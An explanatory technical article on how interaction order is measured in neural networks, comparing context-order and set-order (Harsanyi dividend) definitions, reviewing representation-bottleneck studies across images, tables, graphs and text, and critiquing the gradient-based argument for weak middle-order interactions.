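# Interaction order, representation bottlenecks and generalization in neural networks

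## How interaction order is measured

A neural network turns an input such as an image, a sentence or a row of a table into numbers, for instance a score for each category the input might belong to. The score is seldom just the sum of what each pixel or word adds on its own. For example, the words "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand" mean a novice only when they appear together. Researchers call such a joint effect an interaction. Its order is either the number of input variables that take part in it or the number of other input variables present when it is measured.

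Most of the work on interaction order comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2021 the group reported that pairs of inputs interact strongly when very few or nearly all of the other inputs are present, and weakly in between, which it called a representation bottleneck. Other papers connect high orders with overfitting, where a network fits its training examples in ways that fail on new ones, and with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that disrupt the output. All of these claims depend on how order is defined, and the literature has two definitions that can give the same function opposite extremes of order.

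The measure of interaction order comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player adds to what a group earns. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined an index for the joint effect of players. For two players, the index is an average over all the groups that the pair could join. In *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues split that average by group size.

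### Masking and the score v(S)

To treat a network as a game, a researcher first chooses the players. Each player is an input variable, a unit that the researcher keeps or masks as a whole, and n is the number of players. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (deep neural networks), Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) split each image into 16 × 16 patches and treated each patch as one variable. Their two tabular datasets, on census income and television commercials, have 12 and 10 columns, and each column is a variable.

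For any set S of variables, v(S) is the network's score when only the variables in S keep their real values. The network requires a number in every position, so the researcher fills the masked positions with baseline values. Deng and colleagues use each variable's average over the data, and for images the average pixel value. If N is the set of all variables, v(N) is the score on the intact input and v(∅) is the score when every position holds a baseline value.

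The score has to be a single number. For classification, the group usually uses log[p/(1−p)], where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. The score is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99, so a small change in p changes the score much more when p is near 1 than when it is near 0.5.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, call the best choice of stand-ins an open problem. They start from the average and adjust the baseline values within a small range to reduce the number of large interactions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, use zero when they take a network's internal activations as the variables. Different stand-ins can give the same network different interactions, so every quantity below depends on both the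 network and its stand-ins.

There are 2^n ways to mask an input with n parts. That is 4,096 for a table with twelve columns, which a computer handles easily, and more than 10^77 for an image cut into a 16-by-16 grid.

### The joint effect of two variables

Take two variables i and j, and a set S of other variables that stay visible. S is the context. The joint effect of the pair in that context is

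Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

Δv is what i adds when j is present, v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}), minus what i adds when j is absent, v(S∪{i}) − v(S). Suppose a score is 0 with both words of "green hand" masked, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible, and 1.0 with both visible. Then Δv = 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.7, which is the part of the score that neither word contributes alone. A negative value means that the two variables together add less than the sum of their separate contributions, as happens when they carry the same information. If the score is a sum of separate contributions from each variable, Δv is zero in every context.

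The multi-order interaction of the pair is the average of this effect over all contexts of one size:

I^(m)(i,j) = the mean of Δv(i,j,S) over all sets S of m variables other than i and j.

The context order m ranges from 0 to n−2. The unweighted mean of I^(m)(i,j) over these n−1 values equals the pairwise index from 1999.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that low, middle and high context orders describe the same pair of patches as more of the input becomes visible. Even an interaction of context order 200 is between two patches, which the terminology tends to obscure. In the 2020 technical note, Zhang and colleagues give the example of two eyes in a face. The two eye patches appear with a few scattered others at low m and with almost the whole face at high m.

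Averaging over contexts can make the middle orders look weak, because positive and negative effects cancel in the mean. The number of contexts is the binomial coefficient C(n−2,m), the number of ways to choose m variables out of n−2. There is only one context at m = 0, the empty one, and one at m = n−2, which contains all the other variables. For the twelve-column table, the number reaches 252 at m = 5. If I^(m)(i,j) is near zero, the pair may have little joint effect in any context, or it may have strong effects whose signs differ from one context to the next.

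### Adding the pairs up to the output

Multi-order interactions account for the whole score, which is the group's main reason for trusting them as a description of the network. Deng and colleagues write the decomposition as

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ_i μ_i + Σ_(i≠j) Σ_m w^(m) I^(m)(i,j), with w^(m) = (n−1−m)/[n(n−1)].

Here μ_i = v({i}) − v(∅) is what variable i adds to an otherwise masked input. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it includes both (i,j) and (j,i). Counting each unordered pair once instead requires doubling the weights.

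The weights can be derived by unmasking the variables one at a time in random order. Let φ^(m)(i) be the average amount that i adds to a random context of m others, so that φ^(0)(i) = μ_i. Adding another variable j to the context S changes what i adds by Δv(i,j,S), so φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) is the average of I^(m)(i,j) over all partners j. In a random order, i is equally likely to arrive at each of the n positions, and at position k+1 it adds φ^(k)(i) on average. This amount includes the average of I^(m)(i,j) when k > m, which holds for n−1−m of the n positions. The weight of each I^(m)(i,j) is therefore (n−1−m)/n times the 1/(n−1) from averaging over partners.

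The weights fall steadily as context order rises, from 1/n at m = 0 to 1/[n(n−1)] at m = n−2. With 256 variables, a joint effect of a given size contributes 1/255 as much to the score at the highest context order as at the lowest.

To compare whole networks, Deng and colleagues compute a normalized interaction strength J^(m) for each context order m. They average the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j) over pairs and input samples, then divide by the mean of this quantity over all context orders. J^(m) therefore averages 1 across the orders, and J^(m) = 2 means twice the average strength. A plot of strength against order is called an order spectrum, and J^(m) gives the spectrum by context order.

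This curve does not include the weights w^(m), so the orders at its two ends contribute very unequally to the score even when the curve is equally high at both. Normalization also removes the overall amount of interaction, so a rise at one end lowers the rest of the curve even if the interactions there have not changed. Computing the exact value for images is infeasible, so Deng and colleagues estimate it from 50 correctly classified images, using random samples of pairs and contexts.

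### Harsanyi dividends

Pairs are not the only possible unit. John Harsanyi's work in game theory, from 1963, supplies a quantity for sets of any size, the Harsanyi dividend:

U(S) = Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For a single variable this is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is Δv in the empty context. For three variables the formula takes the score with all three visible, subtracts the scores with two visible, adds back those with one, and subtracts v(∅). Whatever the size, U(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S already accounts for.

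Ren, Li and colleagues illustrate the dividend with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and the dividend is the amount by which this combination shifts a sentiment classifier's score. Masking any one of the three words removes that shift. The dividend therefore corresponds to a logical AND, since it appears only when every variable in the set is present.

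Dividends reproduce the network's score exactly on every masked input, because v(S) equals the sum of U(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set. They are the only quantities with this property. The equality holds for any function, so the exact fit is not evidence about networks in particular. Empirically, most dividends of a trained network are close to zero. Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate most of the networks they examined.

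The set order of a dividend is |S|, the number of variables in its set. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) define order this way in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They also cite the results on context order, and distinguish the two in a footnote, where they note that dividends are the components of multi-order interactions.

In practice, the two kinds of experiment use different numbers of variables because they need different amounts of computation. A researcher can estimate I^(m)(i,j) for hundreds of image patches by sampling contexts, whereas a full list of dividends needs the scores of all 2^n masked inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore tested language models with only ten words from each sentence as variables, which makes 1,024 masked inputs. A middle set order in that experiment means a set of about five words, while a middle context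 order in an image divided into a 16-by-16 grid means a pair of patches with about 127 others as context.

### The identity that links the two orders

Write Δv(i,j,S) in terms of dividends. The score v(S∪{i,j}) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S∪{i,j}. Subtracting v(S∪{i}) removes every subset that lacks j, and subtracting v(S∪{j}) removes every subset that lacks i. Subsets that lack both have now gone twice, and adding v(S) restores them once. Only the sets that contain both i and j survive:

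Δv(i,j,S) = Σ_(T⊆S) U(T∪{i,j}).

Next, average over all contexts S of size m. A particular T with t members counts only when all of T happens to lie inside S. Of the C(n−2,m) possible contexts, C(n−2−t,m−t) contain T, and the ratio of these two numbers simplifies to C(m,t)/C(n−2,t). Therefore

I^(m)(i,j) = Σ_T U(T∪{i,j}) × C(m,|T|)/C(n−2,|T|),

where T runs over all sets of variables other than i and j, and the weight is zero when T has more than m members.

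Zhang and colleagues prove this identity in the appendix to the dropout paper, in slightly different notation. The version in the technical note of the same year has the binomial coefficient upside down. Deng and colleagues give only the version summed over all context orders, in which a set with t members besides the pair has weight (n−1)/(t+1).

When T is empty, the weight is 1 at every m, so a pure pair has a flat spectrum. A set of three variables has weight m/(n−2), which rises linearly from 0 to 1. The larger the set, the longer its weight stays near zero as m increases. With 256 variables, a set of seven has a weight of only 0.03 when half of the possible context is present. At m = n−2 all the weights equal 1, so I^(n−2)(i,j) is the sum of every dividend that includes the pair.

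High context order is therefore weak evidence of interactions among many variables. For example, suppose a table has twelve columns, and each of the ten three-column sets containing the pair (i,j) has a dividend of 0.1, while every other set containing the pair has a dividend of zero. Then I^(m)(i,j) = m/10, so the joint effect grows from 0 in the empty context to 1 in the full one, even though each interaction involving the pair has only three members. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that I^(m) reflects "a mixture of interactions of different orders" and proposed a purified version, J^(m)(i,j), which averages the dividends of sets with exactly m members besides the pair. It is unrelated to the J^(m) that Deng and colleagues introduced a year later. The bottleneck papers use the mixed quantity, I^(m).

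Strong interactions at middle orders are harder to produce. The weight of a set never falls as m rises, so no single dividend can create a peak at a middle context order. A peak requires dividends of opposite sign whose combined effect grows up to some context size and cancels beyond it. A threshold can produce this pattern. If a score jumps from 0 to 1 once at least six of twelve variables are present, every pair has a joint effect of 1 at context order 4, −1 at context order 5, and 0 at all other orders. The measure therefore allows spectra concentrated in the middle, and a network that applied such a threshold to the number of inputs present would have one.

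### Three functions of four inputs

Functions with four inputs are small enough to work through by hand. In each case below, the score is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The context orders are 0, 1 and 2, because a pair leaves only two other inputs.

For the **AND of inputs 1 and 2**, the score is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, regardless of inputs 3 and 4. In any context S, Δv(1,2,S) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the pair's interaction is 1 at orders 0, 1 and 2. Every other pair has zero interaction at every order. The only nonzero dividend is U({1,2}) = 1.

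Suppose the function is the AND of all four inputs. For the pair (1,2), all four scores in Δv are 0 when at most one other input is visible. When both other inputs are visible, Δv = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The pair's interaction is therefore 0, 0 and 1 with zero, one and two other inputs visible, and by symmetry the same holds for every other pair. Only the full set has a nonzero dividend, which is again 1.

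If the score is the **OR of all four inputs**, it is 1 whenever at least one input is present. In the empty context, Δv = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either input alone raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing. In any other context the score is already 1, so Δv = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Every pair therefore gives −1, 0, 0 for contexts of zero, one and two inputs.

For the OR of four inputs, all fifteen non-empty sets have a nonzero dividend, which is 1 if the set has an odd number of inputs and −1 if it has an even number. Each of the four single inputs has U = 1 − 0 = 1. Each of the six pairs has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, each of the four triples has 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1, and the full set has 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 0 = −1.

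| Function | I^(m)(1,2) at context orders 0, 1, 2 | Sum of absolute dividends at set orders 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AND of inputs 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| AND of all four | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| OR of all four | −1, 0, 0 | 4, 6, 4, 1 |

Applying the identity to the right-hand column gives the left-hand one. For the OR at context order 1, the interaction of the pair (1,2) is its own dividend of −1 plus half the dividend of each of the two triples that contain it, so −1 + ½ + ½ = 0. At context order 2, the sum is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The decomposition also gives the correct output. With n = 4, the weights for context orders 0, 1 and 2 are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. The four single inputs contribute 4, and the twelve ordered pairs contribute 12 × 1/4 × (−1) = −3, all from order 0, for a total score of 1.

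Measured by context order, then, the OR of four inputs is as low-order as a function with interactions can be, since all of its strength lies at order 0. Measured by set order, its summed strength peaks at 2, in the middle of the range. This is partly because four inputs form more pairs than triples, while the average size of a dividend is 1 at every set order. With twelve inputs, the same OR would have 924 dividends at set order 6 and only twelve at set order 1. The location of a spectrum's peak can therefore depend on whether a paper sums or averages over sets of the same size.

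### Why OR interactions were added

The OR is a simple rule, but it takes fifteen dividends to describe. Ren, Gao and colleagues give a realistic example, in which a network might recognize sky from any one of many blue patches. Dividends split this single rule into many smaller AND terms, and with ten patches there would be 1,023.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, respond by adding a second kind of term. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one variable of its set is present. Their example is a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to push the sentiment down. The effect is

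I_or(S) = −Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), for any non-empty S,

where N∖T is the full input with T masked. The formula resembles that of the dividend, except that it starts from the intact input and takes variables away. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, point out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

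For the OR of four inputs, masking one, two or three of them leaves the score at 1, so every OR interaction on a smaller set is zero. The only remaining term is the one for the full set, which has set order 4 and a value of 1. The same function has thus appeared at the lowest context order, at a middle set order and at the highest set order, only because the terms used to describe it changed.

Using OR terms alone would cause a similar problem, because an AND of all four inputs breaks into 15 OR interactions (4, 6, 4 and 1 at orders 1 to 4). Li and Zhang therefore use both kinds. They split each masked score into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S), then compute AND interactions (ordinary dividends) from v_and and OR interactions from v_or. Since any split reproduces the scores, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects. To shorten the list further, they let each masked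 score deviate by up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅). Later work computes its set-order spectra from these terms. For example, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) plots the positive and negative strength of the salient AND-OR interactions (those larger than a chosen threshold) at each order.

The analyst has to choose the split because the network does not determine it. Chen and colleagues show this with a function of five inputs that is the sum of three ANDs and the OR of inputs 4 and 5. It can be described exactly with four terms, the three ANDs and the OR, or with six AND terms, by replacing the OR with x4 + x5 − x4∧x5, where ∧ means AND. Choosing the smallest total favours the four-term description here, but on a real network the search for the minimum can stop at different splits.

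Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters for BERT, a language model, on a sentence from a standard sentiment dataset. They ran the search from two different starting points and kept the 100 strongest interactions each time. The two lists overlapped by only 21%, although the network, the sentence and the masking were the same. Two lists with few sets in common could still have similar totals at each set order, so the overlap does not show how far a spectrum would shift. It does show that a particular AND-OR interaction is partly a product of the extraction. Chen and colleagues then looked for interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task.

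## Where middle orders have been found weak

The claim that middle-order interactions are weak in neural networks concerns pairs of variables and context order, so it does not depend on how an analyst splits a score into AND and OR terms. The evidence is plots of J^(m), the strength of pairwise interactions at each context size relative to the average over all sizes. Most come from two papers by overlapping teams, one from 2021 and a longer one from December 2025. Other researchers have since used the same measure on radar images, graphs and pretrained networks, and some of their curves peak at orders where the original curves dip.

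### The 2021 survey

In their 2021 study, Deng and colleagues began with convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. These included AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 20, 50 and 56 layers. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from two sets of smaller pictures, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. To save computation, the team trained on only 50 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 categories. For the census and television tables, they trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. MLP-5 has five layers and MLP-8 has eight, with 100 units in each layer except the last.

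In these spectra, interaction strength is usually high at context orders below 0.1n and above 0.9n, and low around 0.5n. On a 16-by-16 grid, two patches therefore have a strong joint effect when fewer than about 26 or more than about 230 other patches are visible, and a weak one when about 128 are. The spectrum of a ResNet-20 had this shape throughout training on CIFAR-10. The curves changed little when Deng and colleagues tried a second normalization, dividing by the average strength within each image before averaging over images so that a few images with very large interactions could not dominate.

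The two thresholds cannot apply literally to the tables. With twelve columns, a pair has at most ten others as context, which is below the 0.9n threshold of 10.8. With ten columns, the maximum is eight and the threshold is nine. The high orders of a table are therefore its one or two largest context sizes, and its low orders are contexts of zero or one other column.

High-order interactions account for a larger share on the tabular datasets than on the image datasets. Deng and colleagues suggest in a footnote that image classification depends mostly on low-order interactions and tabular classification mostly on high-order ones, so the network has to learn them. That may be right, but the curves only compare shares, so a larger high-order share on tabular data does not mean that these interactions are larger than those on images.

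In their conference slides, Deng and colleagues write that networks tend to encode simple concepts made of a few patches and complex ones made of very many, and are less likely to encode those in between. The measurements support a narrower claim about pairs of patches, since small combinations of patches can also produce high values at the highest orders.

### Sampling pairs and contexts

For each curve, Deng and colleagues used 50 correctly classified images, one from each of 50 categories on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet and five from each category on CIFAR-10. They drew 200 pairs of patches in each image and, for each pair, 100 random contexts at each of 13 orders: 0, 0.05n, 0.1n to 0.9n in steps of 0.1n, 0.95n, and the full context. Each context requires scoring four masked images, so a single curve requires roughly 44 million.

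They sampled only pairs of patches within a radius of two, because networks usually encode stronger interactions between neighbours. A patch has at most 24 such neighbours among the 255 other patches. The spectra therefore describe how neighbouring patches interact as more of the image becomes visible. Patches on a horse's head and tail are not sampled as a pair, although either can be part of the context for another pair.

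Only the first and last of the 13 orders have a single context, so their values are exact for each pair. At 0.05n, the next order up from zero, a pair on the 16-by-16 grid has more than 10^21 possible contexts, of which the estimate uses 100. Sampling so few contexts overstates the strength at the eleven orders in between, because the absolute value of a noisy average is, on average, larger than that of the true one. The reported gap between the ends and the middle is therefore too small, and more contexts would widen it.

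The team also checked how much the estimates vary between samples, using AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They defined instability as the average difference between two repetitions of the calculation, divided by the average value. It was below 0.05 when they sampled more than 100 contexts, and below 0.1 when they sampled more than 200 pairs. Resampling the pairs and contexts would therefore give nearly the same curve for the same images. But instability is averaged over all the sampled orders, so the error at any one order could be larger. The check also did not measure how much the results depend on the choice of images, and the spectrum could look different on images that a network gets wrong.

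For each table, they used 100 rows and every pair of columns, again with 100 random contexts per order. Sampling was hardly necessary, since many orders have fewer than 100 contexts.

### Transformers, point clouds and text

All the image networks in the 2021 survey were convolutional, so the dip might have come from sliding local filters across a picture. In December 2025, Deng and colleagues extended the survey to transformers, which let every part of the input exchange information with every other part, and to networks that classify three-dimensional shapes from clouds of points. They also added GoogLeNet, another convolutional network.

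| Input | Networks | Datasets | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (convolutional) | AlexNet, VGG-16, four ResNets | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet | 2021 |
| Table rows | MLP-5, MLP-8 | Census income, television commercials | 2021 |
| Images (transformers) | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet | 2025 |
| Point clouds | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet | 2025 |
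| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA | 2025 |

They report the same U shape in every row of this table and call the bottleneck universal. The range of networks and data rules out an explanation that applies only to convolution, but it is weaker evidence of a shared learning bias because all of these curves come from the same measure. If the averaging in I^(m) tends to produce a U shape by itself, the shape will also appear across architectures and kinds of data. The U is also much less specific for short inputs, since a ten-word sentence gives only nine points (context orders 0 to 8) rather than 255.

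The 2025 paper also describes middle-order effects as highly variable, which fits poorly with calling them weak. In its example of two patches on a bird's head, the head is recognizable even with almost nothing else visible, and with nearly everything visible, the body, pose and background show what the patches belong to. In between, the context might be part of the body in one sample and scraps of background in another, and Deng and colleagues write that the joint effects "fluctuate strongly with the specific contextual composition". J^(m) averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so effects that fluctuate in this way can cancel.

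Deng and colleagues also followed the spectrum during training. The U shape was present by epoch 10 and remained stable until the end. They conclude that the bottleneck is intrinsic to how networks learn rather than a by-product of convergence. But the spectrum might have been U-shaped before training began, so a curve from epoch 10 cannot show whether learning produced the shape.

### People and half-visible images

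In 2021, Deng and colleagues also argued that people learn most from additional patches of an image when about half of it is visible, which is where the network's interactions are weakest. In their view, people can make out little from a few scattered patches, and another 5% of the patches adds almost nothing new when nearly the whole image is visible. The paper lists among its contributions that it "clearly proves that DNNs and humans use different types of visual concepts".

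The paper illustrates the human side of this comparison with a picture of a horse. There was no experiment with people. The conference slides by Deng and colleagues repeat the comparison for few, medium and many patches, also without human data. The description of people is plausible, and anyone can try it on a photograph, but it relies on intuition.

In *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition*, Feng, Ji and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of an image in steps of 10% and asked 20 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that it contained a specific object. The average rating rose over a narrow range of visibility and barely changed from step to step outside it. The rise came with less of the image visible for photographs than for radar images, which Feng and colleagues attributed to people's prior knowledge of ordinary scenes.

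This gives the intuition some support, but the comparison mixes two different quantities. The gain in confidence from seeing more of an image is the difference between two scores, whereas a pairwise interaction is the difference between two gains.

For example, suppose an observer's confidence depends only on how many of six patches are visible, and is 0, 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 and 10 for zero to six patches. The patches add 0, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0 in turn, so the observer learns most from the third and fourth, when about half the image is visible, which is how Deng and colleagues describe people. The joint effect of a pair of patches is the change from one gain to the next, which is 1, 3, 0, −3 and −1 at context orders 0 to 4.

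The interaction is exactly zero at the middle order, where the gains have stopped rising and have not yet started to fall. An observer who learns most from half-visible images can therefore have a dip in the middle of the spectrum, even with no cancellation between contexts. The example doesn't reproduce the full U shape, because its strongest interactions are at orders 1 and 3 rather than at the two ends. But it means that a weak middle order is no evidence that a network gets little from half an image. Comparing networks with people would require plotting the same quantity for both, such as confidence against the share of the image visible.

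### Radar images

Feng and colleagues asked people for ratings as part of a study of synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. They made new measurements of J^(m) for four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34). The radar images come from MSTAR, which has about 2,500 training images of ground vehicles in ten categories. For comparison, they used ten randomly chosen categories of ImageNet photographs.

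Their sampling was coarser than in the 2021 survey. They used five images per category, a 9-by-9 grid of patches, pairs of adjacent patches and 50 contexts per order. The orders run from 0 to 0.9n in steps of 0.1n, so the curves stop where the upper end of the U begins in the 2021 description.

On the photographs, Feng and colleagues again found stronger interactions at low and high context orders than at middle ones, but on the radar images interactions were strongest at middle orders. AlexNet gained something from high orders, while the other three networks gained almost nothing. The researchers speculate that AlexNet needs more patches to make a confident prediction because it has fewer layers.

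They attribute the reversal to differences in background. A vehicle in a radar image usually stands against a plain background, so the network can recognize it only once enough of the vehicle itself is visible. In a photograph, a few background patches may be enough, since waves suggest a whale rather than a lion. This explanation fits the mathematics of the measure, since a score that jumps once enough patches are present can produce a peak at a middle context order.

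MSTAR also differs from ImageNet in the number and kind of categories and the amount of training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background. Pasting the same objects onto plain and busy backgrounds would test the explanation more directly.

There are also problems in the write-up. The printed formula for J^(m) leaves out the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions would cancel between pairs. The plots' axes start at zero, which suggests that this is a misprint, but it makes the numbers harder to trust. The conclusion describes the radar result the opposite way round from the abstract and the results section. The claim that networks resemble people on radar images is based on comparing human gains with network interactions, the same mismatch as before.

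Even so, if the curves are right, the bottleneck is not universal, because these ordinary convolutional networks, all from families in the 2021 survey, have spectra of the opposite shape on a different kind of image.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the links between them. Most of these networks use message passing, where each node repeatedly updates its state using information from the nodes linked to it. In chemistry and physics, researchers often have to choose which nodes to link. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks from Multi-order Interactions*, studied two standard choices. A K-nearest-neighbour graph links each node to the K nodes closest to it, and a fully connected graph links every pair.

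One study treated the nodes as variables and examined how well several graph networks capture the joint effects of pairs of nodes in contexts of different complexity. According to the study, the way the researcher builds the graph before training restricts which orders the network learns.

Wu and colleagues use "representation bottleneck" to mean a network's failure to learn the most informative order of interaction for its task, rather than a weakness at middle orders. They argue that each task has such an order, and that both ways of building the graph keep the network from learning it and so from reaching the lowest possible loss. By their definition, a network with strong middle orders could still have a bottleneck if the task called for interactions at another order.

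Their remedy is to rewire the graph according to the measured strength of the interactions, so that the nodes that influence a given node change over time. Networks with this rewiring did better than existing graph networks at predicting molecular properties and forecasting dynamical systems. This result fits the diagnosis, but a graph that adapts to the task could also help for reasons that have little to do with interaction order, such as removing links that carry only noise.

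### Pretraining on masked images

The remaining studies come largely from one circle of researchers. Siyuan Li is the first author of both papers on image networks described below, and Fang Wu, who led the graph study, co-authored the first of them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, examined a pretraining method that hides a large part of each image, often 60% or 70%, and trains the network to reconstruct it. The network is then trained on labelled categories. They measured J^(m) for a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 196 patches per image, and compared networks pretrained this way with networks that started from random weights.

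Without pretraining, the transformer favoured interactions at context orders below 0.05n, or fewer than ten other patches. Pretraining strengthened its interactions between 0.05n and 0.5n, and those of the ResNet-50 between 0.1n and 0.55n. Li and colleagues conclude that masked pretraining essentially teaches better middle-order interactions, which they associate with shapes and edges, and that reconstruction quality matters less.

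Part of this comes from different labels, since the transformer's "middle" range starts at 0.05n, while the 2021 survey counts everything below 0.1n as low. Because the curves are normalized, the rise does not show that the pretrained network has more interaction overall.

A more serious difficulty is that the measure itself relies on masking. To find the joint effect of two patches at order 0.5n, a researcher has to feed the network images with about half the patches missing. A network trained from random weights may never have processed such images, whereas the pretrained one has processed them constantly. That exposure alone could change its scores on masked images, whether or not it uses richer features on intact photographs.

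The paper contains some evidence for this reading. Li and colleagues also tested how accuracy falls as they hide more patches, averaging over five runs. Masked pretraining made both the transformer and the ResNet-50 more robust to missing patches, and ordinary training on images with regions cut out or replaced did so to a lesser degree. The networks with stronger middle orders are therefore also the ones trained more on incomplete images. The pretraining method that Li and colleagues propose also fills hidden patches with the image's average colour, which is close to the baseline value that Deng and colleagues use for masking.

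One way to separate the two explanations would be to train a network on masked images without teaching it how patches relate, and then check whether its middle orders rise just as much.

### Designing networks for middle orders

*MogaNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes the bottleneck exists and proposes a convolutional network to overcome it. Citing the 2021 survey, the paper describes middle-order interactions as "empirically proved more discriminative". This overstates the survey, in which networks that Deng and colleagues had trained to favour middle orders were about as accurate as normal ones.

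MogaNet's main building block first applies a 5-by-5 filter to all of its channels, the parallel feature maps that a network computes from an image. It then divides the channels into three groups, which are meant to capture low, middle and high orders. The first group passes through unchanged. The second goes through a 5-by-5 filter with gaps between the positions it reads, so that it spans 9 positions, and the third goes through a 7-by-7 filter with wider gaps, which spans 19. A gate then adjusts how much of the combined result to pass on at each position.

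The MogaNet team also measured new spectra on ImageNet, again with 196 patches per image. DeiT, a transformer, had strong interactions at both extremes and weak ones in the middle. SLaK, a convolutional network with unusually large 51-by-51 filters, also lacked middle-order interactions. MogaNet had more of them than either. These results show the dip in two networks outside the 2021 survey, but they come from researchers who expected to find it and had designed a network to remove it.

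MogaNet is accurate for its size, reaching 80.0% on ImageNet with 5.2 million parameters and 87.8% with 181 million. Li and colleagues write that this efficiency is "probably" due to the middle orders. In a test that added the components one at a time, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.0% in total. Replacing a single 7-by-7 filter with the three-group design raised it from 77.5% to 78.0%. The two largest gains, of 0.7 points each, came from adding the gate and from adding a module that redistributes information across channels. The test measured accuracy but not the spectrum at each step, so it cannot show whether the gains tracked changes in the middle orders.

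The design also conflates a filter's reach with context order. A filter's reach is a distance in the image, while context order is the number of other patches visible, which in the measurements are chosen at random from the whole image. Two neighbouring patches with ten distant patches visible have a low context order, even though any influence from those ten has to travel a long way. In a fully visible image, the same two patches have the highest possible order, even if only their immediate surroundings affect them. Wider filters may change the spectrum, but medium-width filters do not simply correspond to middle-order interactions. SLaK's very large filters, for example, did not give it strong middle-order interactions.

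*Spatio-Temporal Multi-Order Interaction for Video Recognition* (2026) extends the measure from image patches to patches spread over both space and time. The paper applies this version to Kinetics-400, a standard video dataset, to check that a video successor of MogaNet has interactions balanced across orders. Reach and context order differ more in video, because the m visible patches can lie in distant frames as well as in distant parts of the picture.

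## The gradient explanation and what a random function would show

The case for building networks around middle orders depends on the claim that ordinary training neglects them. The 2021 paper offers a proof, which splits a single training step by context order and finds that the middle orders receive the weakest signal. The proof's central step is an average over contexts. Because I^(m) is also an average over contexts, nearly the same arithmetic produces a dip at the middle orders in functions that have learned nothing.

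### Splitting a training step by order

Training changes a network's weights W in small steps. Each step moves W against the gradient of the loss L, which measures how wrong the output is. The loss depends on the weights through the score v(N), so the chain rule gives

ΔW = −η (∂L/∂v(N)) (∂v(N)/∂W),

where η is the step size. The score is a sum of single-variable effects and pairwise interactions, in which I^(m)(i,j) has the weight w^(m) = (n−m−1)/[n(n−1)]. Deng and colleagues differentiate this sum term by term. The step then breaks into one part for the single-variable effects and one part for each pair at each order:

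ΔW^(m)(i,j) = −η (∂L/∂v(N)) w^(m) ∂I^(m)(i,j)/∂W.

They treat the typical size of this part, F^(m), as a measure of how strongly the network learns interactions of order m. The first two factors are the same at every order, so differences between orders come only from w^(m) and the gradient of I^(m).

Since I^(m)(i,j) is the mean of Δv(i,j,S) over C(n−2,m) contexts, its gradient is the mean of ∂Δv(i,j,S)/∂W over the same contexts. The proof takes these gradients to have a mean of zero, the same variance σ² at every order, and no dependence between one context and another. The mean of k independent quantities of this kind has variance σ²/k, so its typical size is σ/√k. With k = C(n−2,m), the result is

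F^(m) ∝ (n−m−1)/√C(n−2,m).

For a table with twelve columns (n = 12), F^(m) relative to its value at order 0 is 0.29 at order 1, 0.034 at order 5, 0.031 at order 6, where it is lowest, and 0.091 at order 10. The curve is a lopsided U. Each end has only one context, so nothing cancels there, and the ends differ only because of the order weight, which makes the right end 1/(n−1) as high as the left for any n.

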